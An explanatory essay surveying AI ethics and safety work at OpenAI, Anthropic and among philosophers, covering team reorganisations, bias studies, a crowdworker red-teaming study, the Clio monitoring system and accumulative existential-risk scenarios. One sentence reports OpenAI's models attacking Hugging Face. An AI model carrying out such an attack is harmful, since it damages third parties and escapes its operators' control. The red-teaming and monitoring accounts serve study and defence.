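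He announced his departure in October 2024, saying that OpenAI's limits on what he could publish had become too restrictive. He also thought that people dismissed warnings from industry as hype. He complained that AI companies cut corners on preventing both biased outputs and catastrophic risks, and wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading laboratory was ready for AGI. OpenAI replied that he would have a wider impact doing independent research, and offered him funding and early access to models. He has since founded AVERI, a non-profit that promotes independent audits of AI companies, an idea from his 2020 report.

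### Which reorganisations ended work

OpenAI closed Brundage's AGI Readiness team when he left. Its economists moved under the new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, which by itself only changed their manager. The rest of the staff went to various teams, and some projects went to Mission Alignment, a new team under Joshua Achiam. There are signs that splitting up this second group was a real loss. OpenAI did not announce a successor to advise it on whether it was ready for AGI, and a colleague of Brundage's left soon afterwards because she could see no place inside the company for that kind of research.

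Mission Alignment, a team meant to promote OpenAI's stated mission of making AGI benefit everyone, lasted less than a year and a half. In February 2026 Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that the team's seven members had moved to other teams and that Achiam would become "chief futurist". He had left by August. It is unclear from the transfers whether anyone continued the team's work, and its purpose was so broad that outsiders would struggle to tell.

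The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded Preparedness, the team that assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July, weeks after OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI denied this. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI preparedness team* that, in both accounts, separate senior staff now handle areas such as biological and cyber risks. Constantin thought that no single team now had a full view of the risks, whereas OpenAI said that all these leaders reported to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, defended the change as a way to integrate safety more closely with model development, according to CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*.

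None of this shows that OpenAI stopped testing for catastrophic risks. OpenAI would have lost a function if nobody there still compared risks across subjects, or if the specialists could no longer delay a launch. In July, Chen (2026) had reported in *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* that one executive would run both research and safety. That could give safety staff earlier access to new models, but it also puts them under someone responsible for building those models.

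The time, computing power and freedom to publish that a team gets are better evidence of a company's support for its work than the team's name. Meyer reports that staff had nine days to test the safety of GPT-4o before its launch in 2024. Superalignment, a team working on controlling superhuman AI, never received the fifth of OpenAI's computing power that the company promised it, according to a Fortune report cited by The Obsolete Newsletter. OpenAI closed the team in May 2024. In both cases, the work suffered while the staff were still in their jobs.

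David Robinson, probably the David G. Robinson who co-wrote the study of users' names, made a similar complaint when he resigned in the autumn of 2026. He had led the writing of safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an essay for The Atlantic on 3 October, he called OpenAI's culture "broken" and said its rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care. He wanted OpenAI to be as rigorous as a nuclear plant. OpenAI replied that it kept strengthening its safety and security practices.

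Robinson mainly criticised "iterative deployment", OpenAI's practice of releasing a system, looking for problems and then improving the safeguards. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) recounts his argument that this practice guarantees periodic failures, which grow as systems become more capable. The staged release of GPT-2 had also relied on learning from use, but the policy team had studied weaker versions while OpenAI held back the strongest.

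## Anthropic's Societal Impacts team

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 because they thought OpenAI was not taking safety seriously enough. Jack Clark, who had directed OpenAI's policy work, soon hired his friend Deep Ganguli to study how AI affects people. Ganguli built a team, which Field (2025) profiled for The Verge in *It's their job to keep AI from destroying everything*. By then the team had nine members, in a company of more than 2,000, and had published on discrimination, elections, jobs and the values of chatbots.

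Ganguli studied electrical engineering and computer science at Berkeley, took a doctorate in computational neuroscience at New York University, and became the first research director of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI. While there, in May 2020, he read OpenAI's paper on GPT-3 and decided he had to get involved. He worked alone at first at Anthropic. Esin Durmus joined him in February 2023, a month before the company launched its chatbot, Claude.

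Discrimination was a natural subject for a safety company. Anthropic was training its models to be "helpful, honest, and harmless", and a model that stereotypes people is not harmless. Bias is also much easier to measure than the catastrophes that worried the founders. If a model keeps stereotyping people after being told not to, its developer has little reason to expect it to follow more important instructions.

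The team works most closely with Anthropic's alignment and policy staff and with its safeguards staff, who enforce the rules on how people may use Claude. In late 2024, for example, the team tested how someone might misuse Claude in an election, and the safety staff used the results to decide what to work on first.

### Paying people to attack a chatbot

For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues recruited 324 Americans to make chatbots misbehave. Most came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and earned $7.50 to $9.50 for every five conversations. At each turn the worker saw two replies and picked the more harmful one. The workers made 38,961 attacks, which drew out replies ranging from offensive language to subtler unethical content.

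The researchers tested models of three sizes, each in four versions:

- a plain language model
- one that had been shown examples of good behaviour
- one that wrote 16 replies and offered only the least harmful
- one trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback

Only the last version became harder to attack as its size increased. The version that chose among 16 replies was the hardest to attack at every size, but often because its answers were evasive.

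Ganguli and his colleagues let the workers decide what "harmful" meant, so it matters who they were. About 50 people made about 80% of the attacks. About two thirds of the workers who answered a survey had a degree, compared with a third of Americans. The researchers didn't know what expertise the workers had, so they couldn't tell whether any of them could judge dangerous advice about chemistry, for example.

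### Asking a model to be unbiased

In *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (2023), Ganguli, Askell and colleagues tested whether a model will avoid bias if someone simply asks it to. One of their questions describes a grandson and grandfather trying to book an Uber and asks which one was uncomfortable using the phone. The text gives no clue, so the right answer is that it can't be determined, and a model that picks the grandfather is relying on a stereotype.

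For the 2023 paper "The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models", Anthropic researchers gave models questions that test for social bias. They tried each question alone, then with a request to avoid stereotypes, and then with a further request to think first about how to do so. With both requests, the largest model's bias score was 84% lower than with the question alone. Without them, larger models were more biased. The researchers concluded that the ability to correct bias appears at about 22 billion parameters.

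The researchers never told the models what bias was, and relied on whatever notion the models had picked up in training. A test on law school admissions shows the drawback. When two students differed only in race, the largest model was 3 percentage points less likely to admit the Black student. When told to ignore race and think before answering, the model discriminated more strongly in the opposite direction and was 7 points more likely to admit the Black student.

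Later work disputes both the size threshold for moral self-correction and the description of it as "moral". *Smaller Large Language Models Can Do Moral Self-Correction* (2024) argues that models below the threshold can do it too. *Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models* (2024) concludes that models are not morally sensitive and make poor use of feedback when correcting themselves. The practical finding may hold even if this second criticism is right, because a prompt can reduce measured bias in a model that has no moral understanding.

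### One hiring decision, from prompt to score

In *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023) tested Claude 2.0 on 70 decisions that someone might hand to a model, including whether to grant a loan, a visa, parole or a second date. They varied the person in each decision across every combination of nine ages, three genders and five racial groups, for a total of 9,450 prompts.

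One prompt describes a 30-year-old white female accountant with excellent grades and glowing references but little experience, and asks whether the firm should offer her a job. "Yes" is the better outcome for the person in every prompt. The scoring works as follows, with invented probabilities:

1. The researchers make the accountant a 60-year-old white man, their baseline, and record the probability that the model answers "yes" rather than "no". Suppose it is 50%.
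2. They convert this to log odds, the natural logarithm of the "yes" probability divided by the "no" probability. Here that is ln(0.50/0.50) = 0.
3. They change only his race, to Black. Suppose the probability of "yes" rises to 73%. The log odds are now ln(0.73/0.27), or about 1.
4. The difference, +1, is the discrimination score for this question. A positive score means the model favours the group over the baseline, and a negative score means it disfavours the group.
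5. A statistical model estimates the average effect of each characteristic across all 70 questions.

Log odds are useful because probabilities can't exceed 100%. If Claude already answered "yes" for the baseline candidate 90% of the time, a score of +1 would mean a rise to only 96%. Measured in percentage points, the bias would look about a quarter as large as in the example above.

Claude 2.0 favoured women, non-binary people and people of colour, and disfavoured people over 60. The effects of race and non-binary gender were smaller when the prompt implied these traits only through a name. Tamkin and his colleagues then added a note saying that it was illegal to consider protected characteristics and asking Claude to imagine the profile without them. This cut the average score to about 0.15, and the new decisions still correlated with the old ones at about 0.92, so Claude was still giving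 different answers to different people.

The researchers could only guess at the cause. The people who rated Claude's answers during training may have had unusual preferences, or Claude may have generalized too far from examples meant to counter racism and sexism. If the second guess is right, a fairness measure caused a classic alignment failure, in which a model applies what it learned in situations its trainers never intended.

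The prompts were single paragraphs, whereas a real employer would have a CV and perhaps an interview. The study also measured what Claude would decide, which a human manager might overrule. Anthropic does not permit customers to automate the high-risk decisions in the test.

### Principles from 1,002 Americans

Anthropic trains Claude partly through Constitutional AI, in which a model judges answers against a written list of principles, called a constitution. Anthropic's staff compiled the list themselves from sources such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. In March 2023 Saffron Huang and her co-founder at the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that promotes public input into technology, proposed working with Anthropic. Huang joined Ganguli's team the following year.

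In *Collective Constitutional AI* (FAccT 2024), Huang, Liao and colleagues describe how they got members of the American public to write a constitution for a chatbot. They recruited 1,002 adults, representative of the country by age, gender, income and region. The participants used Polis, a website where people propose statements and vote on one another's, and cast 38,252 votes on what a chatbot should do. The researchers removed duplicates, abuse and demands that training could not meet, such as reporting crimes, which cut the statements from 1,127 to 275.

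To choose among these, they sorted the voters into two groups with similar opinions and scored each statement by multiplying the shares of the two groups that agreed with it. If 90% of one group and 80% of the other agree, the score is 0.72. A statement supported by 95% of the larger group and 40% of the smaller would easily win an ordinary vote but scores only 0.38. The cut-off was 0.723, which gave the public constitution 95 ideas, the same number as Anthropic's.

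*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a work of legal scholarship, welcomes the approach as more democratic but warns that it still involves a kind of majority rule. The multiplication partly addresses this by giving the smaller group something close to a veto, but it protects only minorities whose votes set them apart. People with a rare disability, for instance, may be scattered across both groups and have no special influence in either.

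About half the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped. The public's constitution put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for disabled people. Anthropic trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same. The public's model was less biased in all nine categories of the benchmark that includes the Uber question, and did about as well as the other model in mathematics and general knowledge. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained at length why scientists think the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer. But the public's model seems to have refused political questions more often.

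The lower bias doesn't show that the model followed the public's principles. Huang and her colleagues could not measure that directly, and *C3AI* (2025) pointed out that nobody had yet tested how far such models follow any particular principle. The sample also excluded people unfamiliar with generative AI, and the researchers could not balance it by race. It is a question for philosophers whether a fair procedure is enough to settle whose values a model should have.

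### Clio

Once Claude had thousands and then millions of users, the team needed to know what they were doing with it, preferably without reading their conversations. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, presented a system that uses AI models to do the reading:

1. A model summarises each conversation and leaves out private details.
2. Software groups similar summaries and discards any group with too few conversations or accounts.
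3. A model writes a title and description for each remaining group, again without private details.
4. Another model checks the descriptions and removes any group whose description still reveals something private.

The researchers tested Clio on 19,476 invented conversations whose subjects they knew, and it recovered the categories with 94% accuracy. They also checked 5,000 real conversations and found no private information in the final descriptions. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested a local copy of Clio and judged Clio's layers of protection insufficient, although Anthropic says its outside auditors failed to identify any user.

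Clio's first large survey covered a million conversations. More than a tenth were about building websites and apps, and users writing in Japanese were more likely than most to discuss care for the elderly. AI ethics researchers could use this kind of social research. Anthropic's safety staff also use Clio to find people who break the company's rules. For that work, they leave out the minimum group size and the final privacy check, and a small number of authorised staff can then trace a suspicious group to individual accounts.

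In one case, many accounts asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but the accounts together turned out to be a spam operation. Clio also helped the team find errors in Anthropic's automatic filters, which had flagged CV advice and Dungeons & Dragons characters' combat statistics as harmful but often missed translations of sexually explicit text.

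Clio looks for patterns across many conversations, so it isn't useful for finding a single person planning something terrible. It also can't show what happens after someone closes the chat. Miles McCain, who built it, told Field that the team is "left to sort of guess" the effect on society.

### From usage data to interviews

Clio became the basis of the Anthropic Economic Index, launched in February 2025, which tracks the work people give to Claude. At first the team published data only on consumer use, and it added business use that September. In 2026 Anthropic released a study of millions of interactions with AI agents, which examined how much people let agents do unsupervised and whether the agents' actions were risky. Safety researchers also study human control of AI, and the team could measure it in daily use.

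To learn about AI's effects outside chat conversations, the team began asking people directly. It started in August 2025 by surveying 132 Anthropic engineers and researchers and interviewing 53 staff about how AI was changing their jobs (Anthropic, 2025). Participants were both hopeful and worried.

In December 2025 the team invited Claude's users to be interviewed by Claude. Nearly 81,000 people in 159 countries took part, in 70 languages, over one week. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* quotes an American freelancer who credited Claude with a correct diagnosis after nine years of wrong ones, and a technical support worker who had lost a job to an AI system. An Israeli lawyer who saved time by having AI review contracts feared losing the ability to read them unaided. Anthropic concluded that the same person often felt both hope and alarm, so the two did not divide people into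 camps.

That finding is interesting because researchers in the field have often divided into camps. But everyone interviewed already used Claude and had volunteered, so the study provides little evidence about people who avoid AI. For interviews completed since late March 2026, Anthropic may combine a person's answers with summaries of their Claude use, which would let researchers compare what people say with what they do.

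### The Anthropic Institute

On 11 March 2026 Anthropic moved the team into a new division, the Anthropic Institute, under Clark. Two other teams also joined the institute. The Frontier Red Team looks for dangerous abilities in new models and had recently used Claude to search the Firefox browser for security flaws, and the Economic Research team studies jobs and growth (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The institute began with around 30 people, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches internal think tank to study AI's impact on society*.

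Anthropic kept its Public Policy team, which promotes the company's positions to governments, separate from the institute. Google, by contrast, moved DeepMind's responsibility team into the division that handles lobbying later that year. Zoë Hitzig, who had studied AI's social and economic effects at OpenAI, was among the institute's first recruits. Her job is to connect the economic research to model training, a link that the Societal Impacts team had largely lacked.

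The institute's agenda, which Anthropic (2026) published in May, covers the economy, security threats, AI in everyday use and the use of AI to build better AI. The Societal Impacts team handles the questions about everyday use, including what happens to a society's beliefs when much of it consults the same few models, whether people who defer to AI get worse at thinking critically, and how much a constitution influences a model once the public is using it. The last question addresses the problem that Huang and her colleagues left open.

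The agenda also includes questions about surveillance, workers' power and how to share the gains from AI, all familiar subjects in AI ethics. None of its questions mentions discrimination or bias, the subjects of the team's best-known early work. The team may still study them, but they are no longer among its stated priorities.

### Which findings changed anything

Anthropic says that the institute "will shape the decisions Anthropic makes" and that the Societal Impacts team's findings already lead to changes in Claude. The evidence for the second claim varies a lot between studies.

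The evidence that the team's research changed what Anthropic did is strongest for Clio. Anthropic closed the spam accounts Clio had found, and McCain told Field that the company made Clio an important part of its safety monitoring after the paper came out. Anthropic also used the crowdworkers' attacks to train its experimental models to be less harmful. Field reports that Anthropic compared the public constitution with its own and made some changes.

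The studies of moral self-correction and discrimination produced useful prompts that any customer could copy, but these prompts do not change Claude itself. In the foreword to Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026), the company's co-founder Daniela Amodei cites the 81,000 interviews and quotes users who had found time to cook with their mothers or read *Hamlet*, but she leaves out the people who had lost their jobs.

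Most team members told Field they wanted their research to have more influence on Claude and Anthropic's other products. Ganguli meets monthly with Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, and they often discuss how to achieve this. The team mostly chooses its own projects, which protects its independence but means that product managers may not be waiting for the results.

### Private data and an employer's approval

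Ganguli argues for working inside a company because it gives him data he could not study anywhere else. He persuaded Huang and another researcher, Kunal Handa, to join him when both had offers to attend graduate school at MIT. They worried most about whether they would be free to publish research that made AI companies look bad. Ganguli told them that he had been so far, and he told Field that in four years he had never felt unsupported by the company's leaders.

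There is some evidence for this. The Clio paper describes faults in Anthropic's own filters, and the discrimination paper reports bias in a model Anthropic was selling. But Anthropic has to approve what the team publishes, so outsiders cannot tell how many other embarrassing studies, if any, went unpublished. Field could check little on her own visit, because public relations staff stayed with her throughout and would not let her see the team's desks, even in a photograph.

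Field also doubted that the freedom would last. President Trump had banned the government from buying "woke AI", and Anthropic had since publicised its efforts to make Claude more politically neutral. A study that found Claude biased against some group could now cause the company trouble in Washington as well as with customers. So far, the team has mostly published faults that Anthropic could fix cheaply.

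Anthropic concedes in *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) that studies by AI laboratories often answer the laboratories' own questions. To let others ask the questions, the team invited three outside groups in the spring of 2026 to design studies using Clio, by then renamed Anthropic Insights. The groups were a language technology laboratory at Stanford, a psychology laboratory at Oxford and the safety evaluator METR, according to Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026). They analysed the results themselves, but Anthropic had chosen the groups and collected the data for them.

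## Philosophers who worked on fairness and on value alignment

Anthropic's public constitution relied on a vote to decide how a chatbot should behave. Iason Gabriel, a political philosopher at DeepMind, had already argued in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) that alignment would need some kind of fair procedure because people will keep disagreeing about morality. Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Seth Lazar, both academic philosophers, have written about both unfair algorithms and the dangers of very capable AI.

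### Six possible targets

Gabriel separates the technical part of alignment from the normative part, the choice of values. He doubts that the two are independent enough for engineers to solve the technical part first and load the values later, as some people hope. The choice of training method may already favour one moral theory. Reinforcement learning, for example, maximises reward, which makes it a natural fit for utilitarianism, the theory that the right action is the one that produces the most happiness. It is harder to see how an agent trained this way would respect rights, which forbid some acts however much good they would do.

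Engineers also can't avoid choosing values by training a machine on examples of human behaviour. Someone still has to decide whose behaviour to include, and a record of what people do doesn't show what they ought to do.

Gabriel then compares six targets for alignment, mostly in the simple case of one person with one machine.

| Target | What the machine does | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What its user tells it to do | It may be too literal, like the god who let King Midas turn everything he touched to gold |
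| Expressed intentions | What its user means | The user may mean to do something foolish or cruel |
| Revealed preferences | What its user's behaviour suggests he or she prefers | People choose things that harm them, and some want to harm others |
| Informed preferences | What its user would want if rational and well informed | A rational, well-informed person can still have cruel aims |
| Interests | What is objectively good for its user | Stealing may be good for the user and still be wrong |
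| Values | What it morally ought to do, as a person or society defines this | People disagree about values, and someone has to choose |

Safety researchers had done a lot of work on revealed preferences. Stuart Russell and others proposed machines that would watch people, work out what they were trying to achieve and help them do it. One difficulty is that any behaviour is consistent with many goals. Another, for which Gabriel cites the economist Amartya Sen, is that people with few opportunities may learn to want less. A machine that gave them only what they seemed to want would perpetuate the discrimination that had lowered their hopes. This argument about social justice counts against a leading technical proposal from AI safety.

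Gabriel prefers values because they can incorporate the other targets. For example, a principle could require a machine to follow its user's directions unless this would harm someone else. Principles can also cover people not yet born, animals and the natural world, which a machine devoted to its user's wishes or interests might ignore.

### Fair principles instead of the true morality

Gabriel looks for moral principles for machines that people could accept as fair despite their disagreements, rather than trying to find the correct moral theory. He gives two reasons. Every major moral theory in the Western tradition either has implications that seem clearly wrong in some cases or leaves too much undecided. And even someone who had found the true theory could not expect to convince everyone else. On this second point he follows John Rawls, the American philosopher of justice, who held that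 reasonable people will always differ about how to live. Building one moral doctrine into a powerful technology would therefore impose it on everyone who rejects it. Gabriel considers three ways to find principles that people could accept as fair.

One approach is to look for principles that people already share, even if they hold them for different reasons. Human rights are the best candidate, since supporters have defended them on African, Islamic, Western and Confucian grounds. But the most widely accepted rights, such as the right not to suffer violence, only rule actions out and don't tell a machine what to aim for. Rights to food or health care would give it more guidance, but fewer people accept them. A 2019 review of 84 published codes of AI ethics found convergence on five principles, including fairness and privacy, but the codes' writers disagreed about what these principles required.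 Companies had written the largest share of the codes, and Africa and Latin America had little part in them.

Another approach uses Rawls's "veil of ignorance". People imagine choosing principles without knowing their own moral beliefs or position in society, so that nobody can favour themselves. Gabriel thinks they would ask for safety and some human control, and perhaps for a rule that AI must do the most for the worst-off people. But they would probably choose different principles for a personal assistant and for a system that allocates welfare payments, and in 2020 it was unclear which kinds of AI would matter most. Philosophers have long complained that the veil leads people to ignore too much of real life. Oklahoma State University's *Unit 5*, a teaching text on justice, accepts this complaint but defends the veil as a way to notice how personal concerns bias our judgement.

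The remaining approach is to combine people's actual views, by calculation or by voting. The difficulty is partly mathematical. Suppose one voter ranks three policies A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so the majority has no consistent ranking. The economist Kenneth Arrow and others proved that every method of combining rankings breaks at least one of a few modest-looking conditions. Voting still has the advantage over the other approaches that people have endorsed the result. But someone must first decide who votes and on what, and a vote on those questions would raise them again. Anthropic's researchers faced this problem when they chose whom to recruit and which statements to remove.

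Gabriel also warns against tying AI too closely to present-day morality, since earlier societies accepted serious injustices. The warning is sensible but in some tension with the rest of his argument. If a fair procedure can produce a morally mistaken result, we need some standard besides fairness to recognise the mistake.

In *The Challenge of Value Alignment*, Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021) argued that technical researchers mostly imagine one person with one agent, and called for more thought about alignment with whole societies. In a 2025 paper in *Philosophical Studies*, Gabriel and Geoff Keeling treated alignment as "the fair treatment of claims". *Positive Alignment* (2026), which is about designing AI to help people flourish, cites that paper.

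### Choosing a rule from behind the veil

In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles* (2023), Weidinger, McKee and colleagues tested the veil on real people. Gabriel and Saffron Huang, who later worked on Anthropic's public constitution, were co-authors. The team recruited 2,508 people living in Britain for five online studies and kept the 2,101 who showed they understood the task.

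Each participant joined a group of four who harvested trees for a cash bonus. The other three members were computer programs, though in most of the studies the participants believed they were human. The four fields ranged from sparse to dense, so some players had an advantage. Each participant chose a rule for an AI assistant that would also harvest trees. It could help the players who were worst off, or it could gather as many trees as possible by helping those with the best fields. Some participants knew their own field when they chose, while the rest, behind the veil, found out only afterwards.

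The researchers reported the effect of the veil as an odds ratio. If half of the people who knew their field chose to help the worst-off, an odds ratio of 2.6 would mean that 72% of those behind the veil did so.

| Study | What was different | People recruited | Odds ratio for choosing to help the worst-off | Odds ratio for standing by a choice that had become costly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic version | 239 | 9.3 | 8.6 |
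| 2 | Larger sample | 890 | 2.6 | 3.8 |
| 3 | Real-time video game | 891 | 2.2 | 3.3 |
| 4 | Participants knew the others were programs | 253 | 4.5 | No significant effect |
| 5 | The rules had no description, only the names "Principle A" and "Principle B" | 235 | No significant effect | No significant effect |

The last column comes from a second question, asked after the harvest, when the researchers gave each participant a new field at random and asked which rule they would choose for another round. The researchers were most interested in people whose earlier choice would now cost them money. Among participants in study 2 who had first chosen to help the worst-off, 66% of those who chose behind the veil kept that rule, compared with 30% of those who had known their field.

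Part of this gap comes from the comparison group, whose members knew they had a poor field when they chose to help the worst-off. Many of them were probably just choosing the rule that benefited them most, so it isn't surprising that they dropped it after moving to a rich field. People didn't stand by every choice they made behind the veil, either. Only 29% of those who had chosen the biggest total harvest there stuck with it when it no longer helped them.

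The results suggest that concern for fairness influenced choices behind the veil more than the wish to insure oneself against ending up in the worst position, the motive economists have often proposed. In study 1, whether participants mentioned fairness when explaining their choice accounted for about 51% of the variation in choices behind the veil, compared with 6.5% for their attitude to risk and at most 2.5% for their politics. But participants gave these explanations after choosing, and some may have been justifying a choice they had made for other reasons.

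The experiments describe how people choose. They support the rule to help the worst-off only if we also accept the moral premise that a principle is justified when people would choose it under fair conditions. Rawls argued for that premise, but no experiment could prove it. Weidinger and colleagues accept that evidence can't settle a question about what ought to be done, though they think it can inform the answer.

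Even someone who accepts the premise has reasons to be cautious. The veil in the experiment hid only a person's field, whereas Rawls's veil also hides moral beliefs, so participants could still rely on their existing views of fairness. They had only two rules to choose from, and in some earlier experiments people preferred a mixture that guarantees everyone a minimum and then maximises the total. Study 5 is also awkward for the theory, because the veil had no significant effect once the researchers removed the words "most disadvantaged", even though participants could see from charts what each rule would do. The researchers think people need language to reason about morality, but the words themselves may have prompted some of the generosity.

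The team told PsyPost that it would like the experiment repeated in more cultures and for other uses of AI (*DeepMind scientists demonstrate the value of using the veil of ignorance*, 2023). A choice about harvesting trees for a bonus of up to £1.50 is very different from a choice about medical care.

### What a fairness score leaves out

Kasirzadeh began with AI ethics. Her early papers on fairness are about what researchers miss when they judge an algorithm apart from the society around it.

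Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, examined a popular definition called counterfactual fairness. It counts a decision about someone as fair if the decision would have been the same had that person belonged to another group. For race, it can be written like this:

P(Ŷ[race := a] = y | x, a) = P(Ŷ[race := b] = y | x, a)

Here *x* is the applicant's actual record and *a* is the applicant's actual race. Ŷ[race := b] is the prediction the software would make if the applicant's race were *b*. The two sides must be equal for every possible prediction *y* and every other race *b*. The definition's original example was software that predicts law students' first-year grades.

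Kasirzadeh and Smart, who worked at Google, ask what it means to change someone's race and nothing else. Their example is Nora, a Latina whose mortgage application a bank rejects. We can easily imagine Nora earning $60,000 instead of $40,000, but it is much harder to say who she would be if she were not Latina. If race does not exist, as some philosophers hold, there is nothing to change. If it is a product of history and power, it can't be changed while the rest of her life stays the same. The idea of changing only race fits best with the view that race is a fixed biological attribute, which Kasirzadeh and Smart reject as scientifically outdated.

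The answer also depends on which imaginary Nora we compare with the real one. A white Nora might have the same credit record, or she might have grown up in a richer district and have a better one. These two versions could get different decisions from the bank. Kasirzadeh and Smart therefore list ten kinds of assumption that designers should state before using the method, including what they take race to be and whom they consulted about it.

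The inventors' best reply is that researchers can change how others perceive a person's race, even if they can't change race itself. Kasirzadeh and Smart are not persuaded, because people also disagree about what it is to perceive race. But the reply works for a limited purpose. OpenAI swapped the names on users' messages, and Anthropic changed one word in a job application, to test whether a model responded to a name or a label. Such tests don't require a theory of race, but a good result doesn't show that the model treats people fairly in general.

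Kasirzadeh turned to statistical measures of fairness in *Algorithmic Fairness and Structural Injustice* (2022). She starts with a dispute about COMPAS, software that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016, reporters at ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, the software had labelled Black people high risk about twice as often as white people. The software's defenders replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for either race. Kasirzadeh observes that both sides assumed fairness meant distributing something correctly, whether errors or scores.

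Following the philosopher Iris Marion Young, she argues that some injustices come from how a society is organised and will remain after any such redistribution. She imagines Mandy, a low-paid single mother in a city where a large technology company has driven up rents. Mandy's landlord evicts her, and she applies for a loan from a bank that uses the company's algorithm. The company's in-house ethicists have made the algorithm satisfy a fairness measure, so Mandy gets the full amount and the company boasts of its commitment to social justice. But she still can't afford to live in the city, and she is now in debt.

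A lender could fairly object that it controls its loans but not the housing market. Kasirzadeh does not claim that fairness measures are useless, and a biased loan algorithm would make Mandy's position worse. Her argument weakens the claim in the press release more than the case for using the measure. She wants designers to share responsibility for changing the conditions that produce unjust outcomes, an idea she also takes from Young.

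### Many small harms and one collapse

The same way of thinking led Kasirzadeh to existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a decline from which humanity never recovers. Most writers on the subject describe a sudden disaster caused by a single superintelligent machine. In Bostrom's famous example, a machine told to make paperclips turns everything, including people, into paperclips. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this the decisive hypothesis and proposes an "accumulative" one alongside it. Her argument has four premises:

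1. Many different AI systems cause local disruption, in areas such as the economy, politics and security.
2. The disruption spreads to the parts of society that are connected to these systems.
3. Disruptions from different sources reinforce one another, so their combined effect is greater than the effects they began with.
4. As they build up, society gets worse at correcting itself, until an event it could once have survived causes a permanent collapse.

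She illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have ruined public debate, household devices are easy to hack, governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash and riots follow. People no longer trust official information, so governments struggle to restore order, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

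Kasirzadeh argues that the harms ethics researchers study could be early stages of the catastrophe safety researchers fear. If she is right, the usual division of labour between AI ethics and AI safety is a mistake. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of machine learning, said in 2023 that Timnit Gebru's concerns were not as "existentially serious" as his own. Kasirzadeh recommends central control over the most advanced AI, as with nuclear weapons. For accumulating harms, she wants a network of regulators who watch different sectors and share what they find, much as financial regulators look for risks to the whole banking system.

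The strongest objection to her argument is that societies have often collapsed without ending humanity, and survivors have rebuilt. Kasirzadeh answers that the modern world is much more closely connected, so a failure in one place spreads everywhere, as covid-19 did. The pandemic did spread quickly, but it also showed that a connected world can absorb a shock, and the same connections helped scientists share data and develop vaccines. Her argument depends on the fourth premise, that AI will weaken society's resilience faster than people can restore it. She gives reasons to think this is possible but no evidence of how likely it is, and she calls for computer simulations to study it.

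In the 2040 scenario, cyberattacks and distrust cause most of the events, while discriminatory profiling plays a small part. Kasirzadeh accepts that some social harms have no existential implications. A funder who cared only about existential risk could agree with her and still give nothing to research on biased hiring software. Unfair treatment is bad enough in itself to justify that research, even without a risk of catastrophe.

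Safety researchers have noticed the idea. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a widely discussed paper on how people could gradually lose control to AI, cites it as related work. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) places the two papers in a new class of scenarios. It accepts that attention to gradual change makes forecasts more realistic, but criticises what these scenarios leave out.

### Lazar and Nelson on the terms of AI safety

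Seth Lazar, a professor at the Australian National University, studies the power that people exercise through computing systems. He asks separately what such power is for, how its holders use it, and whether they are the right people to have it. A social media company might remove harmful posts, which is a good purpose, but do so under secret rules and without anyone having authorised it. By this standard, even a perfectly aligned system could be illegitimate. According to his Tech Policy Press author profile, his book on the subject, *Connected by Code*, grew out of a lecture he gave in 2023 and is forthcoming from Oxford University Press.

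In July 2023 Lazar and Alondra Nelson published *AI safety on whose terms?* in *Science*. Nelson, a sociologist, had run the White House science office and led its work on a "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights". Britain had just put £100 million into a new AI taskforce and was planning a summit on AI safety. Lazar and Nelson warned that governments were about to rely on an inadequate technical research agenda. They also pointed out that AI companies were reportedly investing in safety research while cutting the teams that dealt with harm from existing products.

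Lazar and Nelson called for a "sociotechnical" approach, which studies a system together with the people and institutions around it. For example, engineers might show that a model gives accurate medical advice, but patients could still suffer if a hospital used it to replace nurses and left nobody to notice its mistakes. They thought that only this approach could limit the dangers of advanced AI, present or future. On their view, technical researchers can't solve even their own problems alone, so adding bias to the list of safety topics wouldn't be enough.

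Mike Solana, a vice president at the investment firm Founders Fund, objected to widening the term "AI safety". He complained in Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* that doing so confused the survival of civilisation with the diversity of people in generated pictures. Philosophers have since argued, in *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), that the field should include every effort to prevent harm from AI, including work on bias and privacy, and that each should be judged on its merits. Solana could accept that proposal and still put preventing extinction first, because grouping these efforts under one name does not settle how to divide funding among them.

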